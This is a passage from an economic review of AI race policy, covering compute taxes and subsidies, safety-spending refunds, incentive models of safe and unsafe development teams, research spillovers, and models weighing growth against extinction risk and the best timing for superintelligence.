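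Wyden's staff put spending on data centers by the largest cloud companies at roughly $700 billion in 2026. Lautz and colleagues cite a lower Goldman Sachs estimate of $581 billion, which covers all capital spending by a few of these companies. A 10 percent levy on $700 billion would raise $70 billion if spending didn't fall. But much of that spending serves existing customers, so only part of it goes into the race.

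### When expensive compute makes AI safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what happens to safety when the price of compute changes. Each lab buys compute at price r and divides it between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ). These produce

p = B·Xₚ^β and s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ).

Here p is the lab's performance and s is its odds of not causing a disaster, so s = 19 means a 95 percent chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive compute is, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow as compute increases. The key parameter is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

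The labs compete in a lottery contest for a prize worth 1, and each lab's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance. If any lab causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every lab loses d. With σ as the chance that no lab causes one, a lab's expected profit is

σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xₛ + Xₚ).

Substituting the formula for p into the one for s gives

s = (A/B^θ)·Xₛ^α·Xₚ^(−θβ).

If a lab multiplies both kinds of compute by c, its safety odds change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Halving both therefore makes the lab safer if θβ is greater than α, because the drop in performance raises the odds by more than the drop in safety research lowers them.

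A higher price has this effect. When two identical labs have each chosen their best split, their spending is

rXₛ = ασ(½ + d)/(1 + s) and rXₚ = βσ[¼ − θ(½ + d)/(1 + s)].

The price of compute appears only on the left of each equation. At a given level of safety, labs therefore spend the same amount of money whatever the price, so doubling it halves both kinds of compute. Safety stays the same if θ = α/β. A higher price makes AI safer if θ is greater than α/β and more dangerous if θ is smaller.

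Jensen and colleagues found this rule by solving the model numerically for many sets of parameters. Their introduction states the condition the other way round, but their equations and Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, match the version here.

When α and β are both 0.5, the cutoff is θ = 1. Suppose that each of the two labs would lose as much in a disaster as the prize is worth, and that each initially has a 5 percent chance of causing one. The chance of a disaster is then 9.8 percent. Doubling the price of compute lowers that chance to 8.7 percent if θ is 2, but raises it to 12.2 percent if θ is zero, which means that better performance doesn't make safety any harder.

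A regulator would therefore need to know θ before deciding whether to tax compute, and there is little evidence about its value. As an example of when cheaper compute might improve safety, Jensen and colleagues cite research in which language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved similarly as the models grew. Their model also does not include time, so it leaves out the extra time for safety research that makes delay valuable in Gan's model.

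### Subsidizing one lab

A government could also subsidize compute for only one lab. Jensen and colleagues find that a small subsidy can reduce safety, while a large enough one can bring the chance of a disaster as close to zero as the government likes. With a small subsidy, the favored lab and its rivals still compete on performance, but a very large one leaves the rivals almost no chance of winning, so the favored lab can put its cheaper compute into safety.

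That result assumes that better performance helps a lab only by beating its rivals. A lab that also wanted better performance for other reasons, such as selling a better product, might keep pursuing it even without rivals. The government would also have to pay for one company's dominance.

If the government can afford only a modest subsidy, the choice of lab matters. In one set of examples, one lab gets twice as much performance from the same compute, and the subsidy halves the price for whichever lab receives it. When any lab can cause a disaster, the result depends on θ:

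- If θ is low, helping the more productive lab is worse for safety than helping its rival. Both labs are willing to invest in safety, but a wider gap pushes the weaker one to cut corners.
- If θ is moderately high, the more productive lab should get the money. A bigger lead relieves the pressure on it, and the weaker lab would have cut corners anyway.
- If θ is very high, the best choice is to subsidize neither, because cheaper compute mostly buys dangerous performance.

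Whether the more cautious lab should get the subsidy depends on why it is cautious. Suppose one lab thinks safety is hard to achieve, its rival thinks it is easy, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Helping the cautious lab is then better if the two disagree enough, but if they disagree only somewhat, it often makes a disaster more likely because the rival responds by taking more risks.

A lab may instead be cautious because it has more to lose from a disaster. In many of these cases, the subsidy does more good if it goes to the less cautious lab. A lead makes that lab less desperate, and the cautious one won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. Jensen concludes that changing prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that conditional payments, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, are probably much better.

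### Punishing unsafe labs and rewarding safe ones

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) studies incentives that depend on what each team does. In each round of the modelled race, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money and limit its speed to 1, or skips them and moves at a higher speed, u. The winner gets a large prize, but a team that always skips precautions has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. Teams tend to copy others that are doing better rather than calculate their best strategy.

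Two unsafe teams finish u times as fast as two safe ones but lose the prize with probability p. Safe development is therefore better for the teams as a group if u(1 − p) is less than 1, or p > 1 − 1/u. Copying leads teams to safe development only if p > 1 − 1/(3u), because an unsafe team always beats a safe one to the prize. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the cutoffs are 33 and 78 percent. At risks between these cutoffs, teams drift into unsafe development even though they would all do better being safe. The three risk levels in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, 10, 60 and 90 percent, fall below, between and above the cutoffs.

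Jensen and colleagues describe the incentives in this model as government taxes and subsidies, but in the model safe teams apply them directly. They give up some of their own speed to slow an unsafe rival or speed up a safe one. Between the cutoffs, punishment reduces unsafe development even if it slows the punisher as much as the target. Rewards help only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. For example, if a reward adds 3 to the recipient's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's, teams that give rewards can displace unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 44 percent. Safe teams that accept rewards without giving any then displace the givers.

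Punishment can lead to overregulation when the risk is low. At a risk of 10 percent, unsafe teams earn about 1.35 times as much as safe ones, and a powerful punishment that is easy to impose can eliminate development that was worth the risk. Rewards don't have this effect in the model. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and punishment when the risk is clearly high.

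That advice depends on the model's assumption that a setback harms only the team that took the risk. If each setback also harmed outsiders by nine times the value of the prize, the lower cutoff would fall from 33 percent to about 3 percent, and overregulation would be much less of a worry.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a scheme that lets teams choose whether to promise to be safe and punishes only those that break the promise. In a short race, this produces good outcomes at every risk level. Teams facing a low risk can decline to promise.

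Other extensions add the public to the model. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users decide when to adopt an AI system and how often to check it, and weak enforcement allows unsafe developers to survive or even take over. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) builds on an earlier finding that regulation works only if users base their trust in developers on how well regulators perform. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes as a limitation that most of these models assume a race with a single winner.

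### A levy that pays for safety work

The government could combine the two approaches by taxing compute for capability research and using the money to refund part of what labs spend on safety. If t is the tax rate and g the share of safety spending refunded, the price of capability compute relative to safety compute rises from 1 to (1 + t)/(1 − g).

Even a low levy can change the price of capability relative to safety a lot at first, because labs spend far more on capability. In Gan's baseline they spend ten times as much, so a 5 percent levy would pay for a 50 percent refund and raise the relative price to 2.1. As labs did more safety work, the levy would have to rise to cover the refunds.

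In Jensen and colleagues' model, lowering the price of safety compute makes AI safer, and so does raising the price of capability compute if θ is above zero. The policy therefore improves safety on both sides of the cutoff at θ = α/β. The table continues the earlier example, in which each lab starts with a 95 percent chance of not causing a disaster.

| θ | Chance of disaster at the original price | With the price of all compute doubled | With half of safety spending refunded | Levy needed to pay for the refund |
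|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8% | 12.2% | 7.8% | 31% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 9.8% | 7.3% | 40% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 8.7% | 7.2% | 64% |

The refund does better than the higher price in every row, and the labs as a group get all their money back. Gan found that labs respond to compulsory safety work by racing faster, and the levy also counteracts this.

The government could divide the levy's revenue among labs in proportion to their safety spending instead of fixing the refund rate. The labs would then compete for the money in a lottery contest. Even three labs with no interest in safety would spend two thirds of the revenue on it, so the usual overspending in contests would be useful. But the incentive per unit would be weaker than with a fixed rate, because a lab that spends more on safety also reduces the refund on what it was already spending. With three labs, the 5 percent levy would raise the relative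 price to about 1.55 instead of 2.1.

### Relabeled research and untaxed rivals

A lab could defeat the policy by relabeling capability research as safety research. At the rates in the first row of the table, each dollar it relabeled would save it 31 cents in levy and earn it a 50-cent refund. With Gan's baseline shares, labs could double their reported safety spending by relabeling a tenth of their capability research, without doing any more safety work.

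Inspectors would struggle to prevent this, because both kinds of research use the same chips and some projects serve both purposes. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, can make it both safer and easier to sell. Paying for results, as in Jensen's example of a safety audit, would leave less room for relabeling, but labs might then train their models to pass the audit.

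A different weakness is that a levy reduces total effort less when only one country imposes it. In the lottery contest with valuations of 180 and 60, a 50 percent levy on both contestants cuts total effort from 45 to 30. If only the stronger contestant's country imposes it, the total falls only to 40, because the weaker contestant raises its effort from 11.25 to 13.3. If only the weaker contestant's country imposes it, the total falls to 32.7, because the stronger contestant also reduces its effort. A country with the leading labs therefore has the most to gain from persuading others to join.

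These figures assume labs stay where they are. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes, and Wyden's staff have yet to decide how to treat foreign data centers that serve US customers. If labs trained their models abroad, the levy would not slow them down or raise money for refunds.

Irwin and colleagues would avoid this problem by collecting their token tax where people use a model rather than where the company runs it. A country with a large market could tax training in the same way, by requiring every company that sells a model there to pay the levy on the compute used to train it. But the country would have to rely on foreign companies' records, and the levy wouldn't cover a lab's best models if the lab kept them for its own use.

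## Whether less spending is better when the race produces innovation

When two lobbyists compete for a contract, the loser's advertisements are usually useless afterward, but a losing research team may leave behind data, methods and trained staff that others can use. Cutting effort can therefore be beneficial in a lobbying contest but harmful in a research contest with the same rules.

The same goes for a cap that backfires, such as the cap of 25 that raises total effort from 40 to 50 in the running example. The extra 10 units may be waste when the contestants are lobbyists, but when they are researchers and the speed of discovery is proportional to total effort, the cap cuts the expected wait by a fifth. Che and Gale were thinking of this possibility when they suggested that limiting research spending could bring innovation sooner.

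### Too much research or too little

Two effects move research spending away from the level that would be best for society. A firm that wins a race takes profit from its rivals and counts it as a gain, although society gains nothing from the transfer. This effect, called business stealing, leads to too much research. Spillovers have the opposite effect, because other people learn from a firm's discoveries and the firm ignores their benefit when deciding how much to spend.

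Loury (1979) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) built early models of patent races. As *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) describes them, spending raises the rate at which a breakthrough may arrive, but past spending does not affect the current chance of success. If the rate is proportional to spending, a firm's chance of finishing first equals its share of total spending. The race is then a lottery contest in which more total spending also brings the discovery sooner.

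Suppose two firms each value a patent at 60 and discount the future at 5 percent a year. Each unit a firm spends at the start adds 0.01 to the yearly rate of breakthroughs. A firm that spends x out of a total of X then expects a profit of

60x/(X + 5) − x.

Together the firms spend about 29.4, and the expected wait is 3.4 years. If the discovery is worth 60 to society, the same as the patent is worth to its owner, the best total is only 12.3, with an expected wait of 8.1 years. The race brings the discovery sooner, but the extra speed costs more than it is worth. If other people also benefit, the best total is higher. It matches what the firms spend when the discovery is worth about 236 to society, nearly four times the patent's value to its owner, and if the discovery is worth more than that, the firms spend too little.

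As in other lottery contests, a cap would not raise total effort here, so it would not speed up discovery. Che and Gale's suggestion applies only to races that the highest spender is almost certain to win.

### Estimates of the two forces

To separate the two forces, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, measured how much firms overlapped in the fields where they patent and in the industries where they sell. Two firms can be close in one sense and not the other, which makes it possible to test whether a firm gains from research by firms with similar technology and loses from research by its competitors.

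A boom in a field could raise both research and profits, which would make spillovers look larger than they are. Bloom and colleagues therefore also used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter the cost of research for reasons unrelated to such booms. They found that the gross social return to research was at least twice the private return.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and covered 1,985 US firms. The median firm had $2.345 in sales for each dollar of accumulated research, which gives

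private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 13.6 percent

social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7 percent.

The first number in each bracket is the effect of a firm's research on its own output. The 0.043 is business taken from rivals, and the 0.231 is the effect on the output of firms with similar technology. About 10 of the 13.6 points of private return therefore come from taking business from rivals, which is not a gain to society. But other firms receive 54 of the 57.7 points of social return. With the 2013 data, the same method gave a private return of 20.7 percent and a social return of 55.0 percent.

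These calculations assume that all firms are the same size and equally connected, and that half of rivals' losses are lost output rather than lower prices. The causal evidence is also mixed. When Lucking and colleagues used tax incentives to test for causation, the estimated effect of technology spillovers on firms' market value fell by two thirds, but the effect on productivity, which is used to calculate the social return, rose slightly.

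Bloom and colleagues found that research by smaller firms has lower social returns because these firms tend to work in technological niches. A cap that moved research from large firms to small ones could therefore reduce spillovers even if total spending stayed the same.

A second method uses figures for the whole economy. Lucking and colleagues simplify a formula from Jones and Williams (1998). In their version, the social return equals yearly growth from new ideas divided by research's share of output. If new ideas raise output by 1 percent a year and research takes up 2.5 percent of output, the return is 40 percent.

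This formula attributes all growth from new ideas to measured research, and it assumes that researchers never duplicate one another's work, though racing teams often do. If 10 percent more research produced only 5 percent more new ideas, the return in this example would halve to 20 percent.

Both methods suggest that spillovers outweigh business stealing on average, so a general limit on research spending would probably do harm. They are much less informative about a particular race in which teams duplicate one another's work or keep their findings secret. They also measure output, so they leave out any risk of catastrophe.

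### Rushed research

Racing can also make each unit of research less useful. Hill and Stein studied structural biologists, who compete to be first to publish the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In their model, a scientist who spends longer on a project does better work but runs a greater risk that someone else will publish first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so scientists rush them the most.

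Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. They measured each project's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite it, based on facts known in advance, such as the type of protein. Scientists finished projects at the 90th percentile of potential more than two months faster than those at the 10th, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

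The link between potential and low quality was weaker among federally funded groups whose mission was to cover many kinds of protein rather than to publish first. This suggests that the link doesn't arise only because important proteins are harder to work on. In a survey experiment across several sciences, researchers also said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks if they believed a project was very competitive.

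Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but usually by running a new experiment. Assuming $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that these repeat experiments have cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. A wider range of cost estimates gives $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

However, other scientists evidently found much of the losers' work useful. Kellogg Insight (2025) describes related research by Hill and Stein in which papers from teams that came second received 21 percent fewer citations than those from winners.

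A spending cap would not necessarily make researchers more careful. In Hill and Stein's model, researchers rush because they have rivals, so a cap that drew in more teams, as Brazil's limits drew in more candidates, could make them rush more. A rushed AI project could also end in a catastrophe that later teams couldn't undo, whereas they can redo a poor protein structure.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

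In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop, given that AI could speed up growth but might also cause human extinction. In the model, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that carries the same extinction risk every year.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, the yearly risk is 1 percent, and people value a year of life today at six times a year's consumption. In a simple version of the problem, the planner picks the number of years, T, that maximizes the chance of survival multiplied by yearly well-being at the end:

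e^(−0.01T) × u(c), where c = e^(0.1T).

If well-being from consumption c is u = 6 + ln c, the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction, because consumption rises 55-fold. If extra consumption loses its value faster, with u = 7 − 1/c, the planner stops after about 4.5 years, with about a 4 percent chance of extinction. The result therefore depends heavily on how much already rich people would gain from becoming richer. The planner also accepts far more risk if AI can reduce deaths from other causes.

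The model's weak point is that it assumes a constant yearly risk, so waiting never makes AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds safety progress to the model. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden reported that a pause is optimal in some cases.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume instead that society learns about a technology's dangers over time. They conclude that society should adopt it gradually, typically slowly at first and then faster. If the potential damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason for slower adoption.

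As a simplified example, suppose that adopting a technology a year early is worth 1 but carries a 2 percent chance of permanent damage that another year of study would have prevented. The damage starts at 1 a year and grows with the technology. At a discount rate of 8 percent, damage that grows by 2 percent a year has a present value of about 17. The expected loss is then 0.33, so early adoption is worthwhile. If the damage grows by 7 percent a year, its present value is 100 and the expected loss is 2, so it is better to wait.

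The best objection to waiting is that people may not learn much from it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing in *Against racing to AGI*, but they also present the argument that slowing AI could slow safety work, because safety researchers need powerful systems to study and may need AI's help with the research. Gradual adoption partly answers the objection, since it allows some use of AI from the start.

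Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms adopt a technology inefficiently when they don't bear all the damage it causes. A rule that treats every sector alike helps but is generally not enough. According to a Quartz article that MIT News quotes, Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favor a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors.

### What delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might eventually prevent many of these deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) treats them as the main harm of waiting and counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that these people have 40 years left on average, but would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then raises their life expectancy if the chance of catastrophe, p, is below about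 97 percent, because (1 − p) × 1,400 is then greater than 40.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. If safety research is making progress, waiting may be better than either. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5 percent of them die during a year's wait. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year. Waiting a year then raises a person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 50 to about 54 percent. If the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent, the same wait lowers the person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 85 to about 84 percent.

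The table gives the best delay in some of Bostrom's scenarios, with and without a 3 percent yearly discount on future years of life.

| Chance of catastrophe if launched now | Safety never improves, no discount | Safety never improves, 3% discount | Risk falls 10% a year, no discount | Risk falls 10% a year, 3% discount | Risk falls 50% a year, either discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
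| 50% | None | Never launch | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | None | Never launch | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 4.6 years |

Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive once researchers have the finished system to study, so in many scenarios the best plan is to develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it. This favors a waiting period before release over an early cap on training compute. Bostrom also warns that a pause could shift work to less scrupulous developers, or let better chips and algorithms accumulate and cause a more dangerous burst of progress afterward.

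In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, people's actual preferences and their consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence.

Leaving out future generations affects the calculation most. If only living people count, a 50 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of half of humanity. For anyone who also cares about later generations, extinction is far worse. Bostrom acknowledges that, from that point of view, even very long delays can be best if they reduce the risk of extinction, and he leaves the full analysis for later work.

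### A simple test

These arguments can be combined in a rough test. Suppose each unit of effort costs 1, gives others a benefit of s and imposes an expected harm of h. If a policy reduces effort without changing who wins, each unit saves 1 + h and loses s, so cutting effort helps when

1 + h > s.

Lobbying that is pure waste has an s of zero, so cutting it helps even if the lobbying does no other harm. Cutting ordinary research probably doesn't help. Lucking and colleagues estimate that each dollar of research adds about 54 cents a year to other firms' output, so s exceeds 1 if the knowledge stays useful for two years or more.

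Both s and h should include only what the policy changes. If a rival would have made the same discovery a year later, s is the value of having it a year sooner. If a slowdown only postpones a danger, h should not count that danger as avoided.

For frontier AI, the answer depends mostly on h, which nobody can measure well. Suppose a catastrophe would be as bad as losing $1,000 trillion, which is less than ten years of world output. If $1 billion of spending adds one in a million to the chance of catastrophe, h is 1. With an s of 3, cutting spending helps if each billion adds more than two in a million. Wyden's staff put data-center spending by the largest cloud companies at $700 billion a year, and at that level the break-even point is an added risk of 0.14 percent a year. Gan assumes a risk for racing labs hundreds of times higher, which favors cutting spending, but someone who put the risk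 at one in a million a year would conclude that cuts do harm.

### When a cap raises effort or changes the winner

A cap can also change who wins, so the test needs another term. If the contestants' valuations match the value to society, a policy changes total welfare by

change in the prize's average value to its winner + (s − 1 − h) × change in effort.

The table applies this to the all-pay auction with valuations of 180 and 60. A 100 percent tax and a cap of 10 both halve total effort to 20, while a cap of 25 raises it to 50. Only the caps change each contestant's odds of winning, which lowers the prize's average value to the winner by 40.

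| Change in welfare | Tax of 100 percent | Rigid cap of 25 | Rigid cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure waste (s = 0, h = 0) | +20 | −50 | −20 |
| Useful research (s = 3, h = 0) | −40 | −20 | −80 |
| Very useful research (s = 6, h = 0) | −100 | +10 | −140 |
| Useful but dangerous research (s = 3, h = 6) | +80 | −80 | +40 |

The cap of 25 helps only if s is greater than 5 + h, so the extra research effort must benefit others enough to make up for the less suitable winner. The cap of 10 helps only if h is greater than 1 + s, a much stricter condition than the one for the tax.

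Valuations may be a poor guide to which contestant should win. Let D be society's gain when the stronger contestant wins instead of the weaker. Either cap lowers the stronger contestant's chance of winning from five in six to one in two, so society loses D/3. The table assumes that D is 120, the gap between the valuations. If the stronger contestant were a careless lab and society would be better off by 60 if the rival won, either cap would gain 20 from the change in odds. Even if all effort were wasted, the cap of 25 would then raise welfare by 10 after subtracting the extra effort it causes.

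Disagreements about D may explain some opposition to limits on AI. In the last row of the table, the cap of 10 gains 80 by reducing effort, so it is worthwhile unless D exceeds 240. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) name three dangers of a race between the United States and China: being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI. An American official who feared a Chinese victory above all would give D a very high value and might reject a common limit that made the race closer. But Rendall and colleagues point out that racing doesn't guarantee an American victory either.
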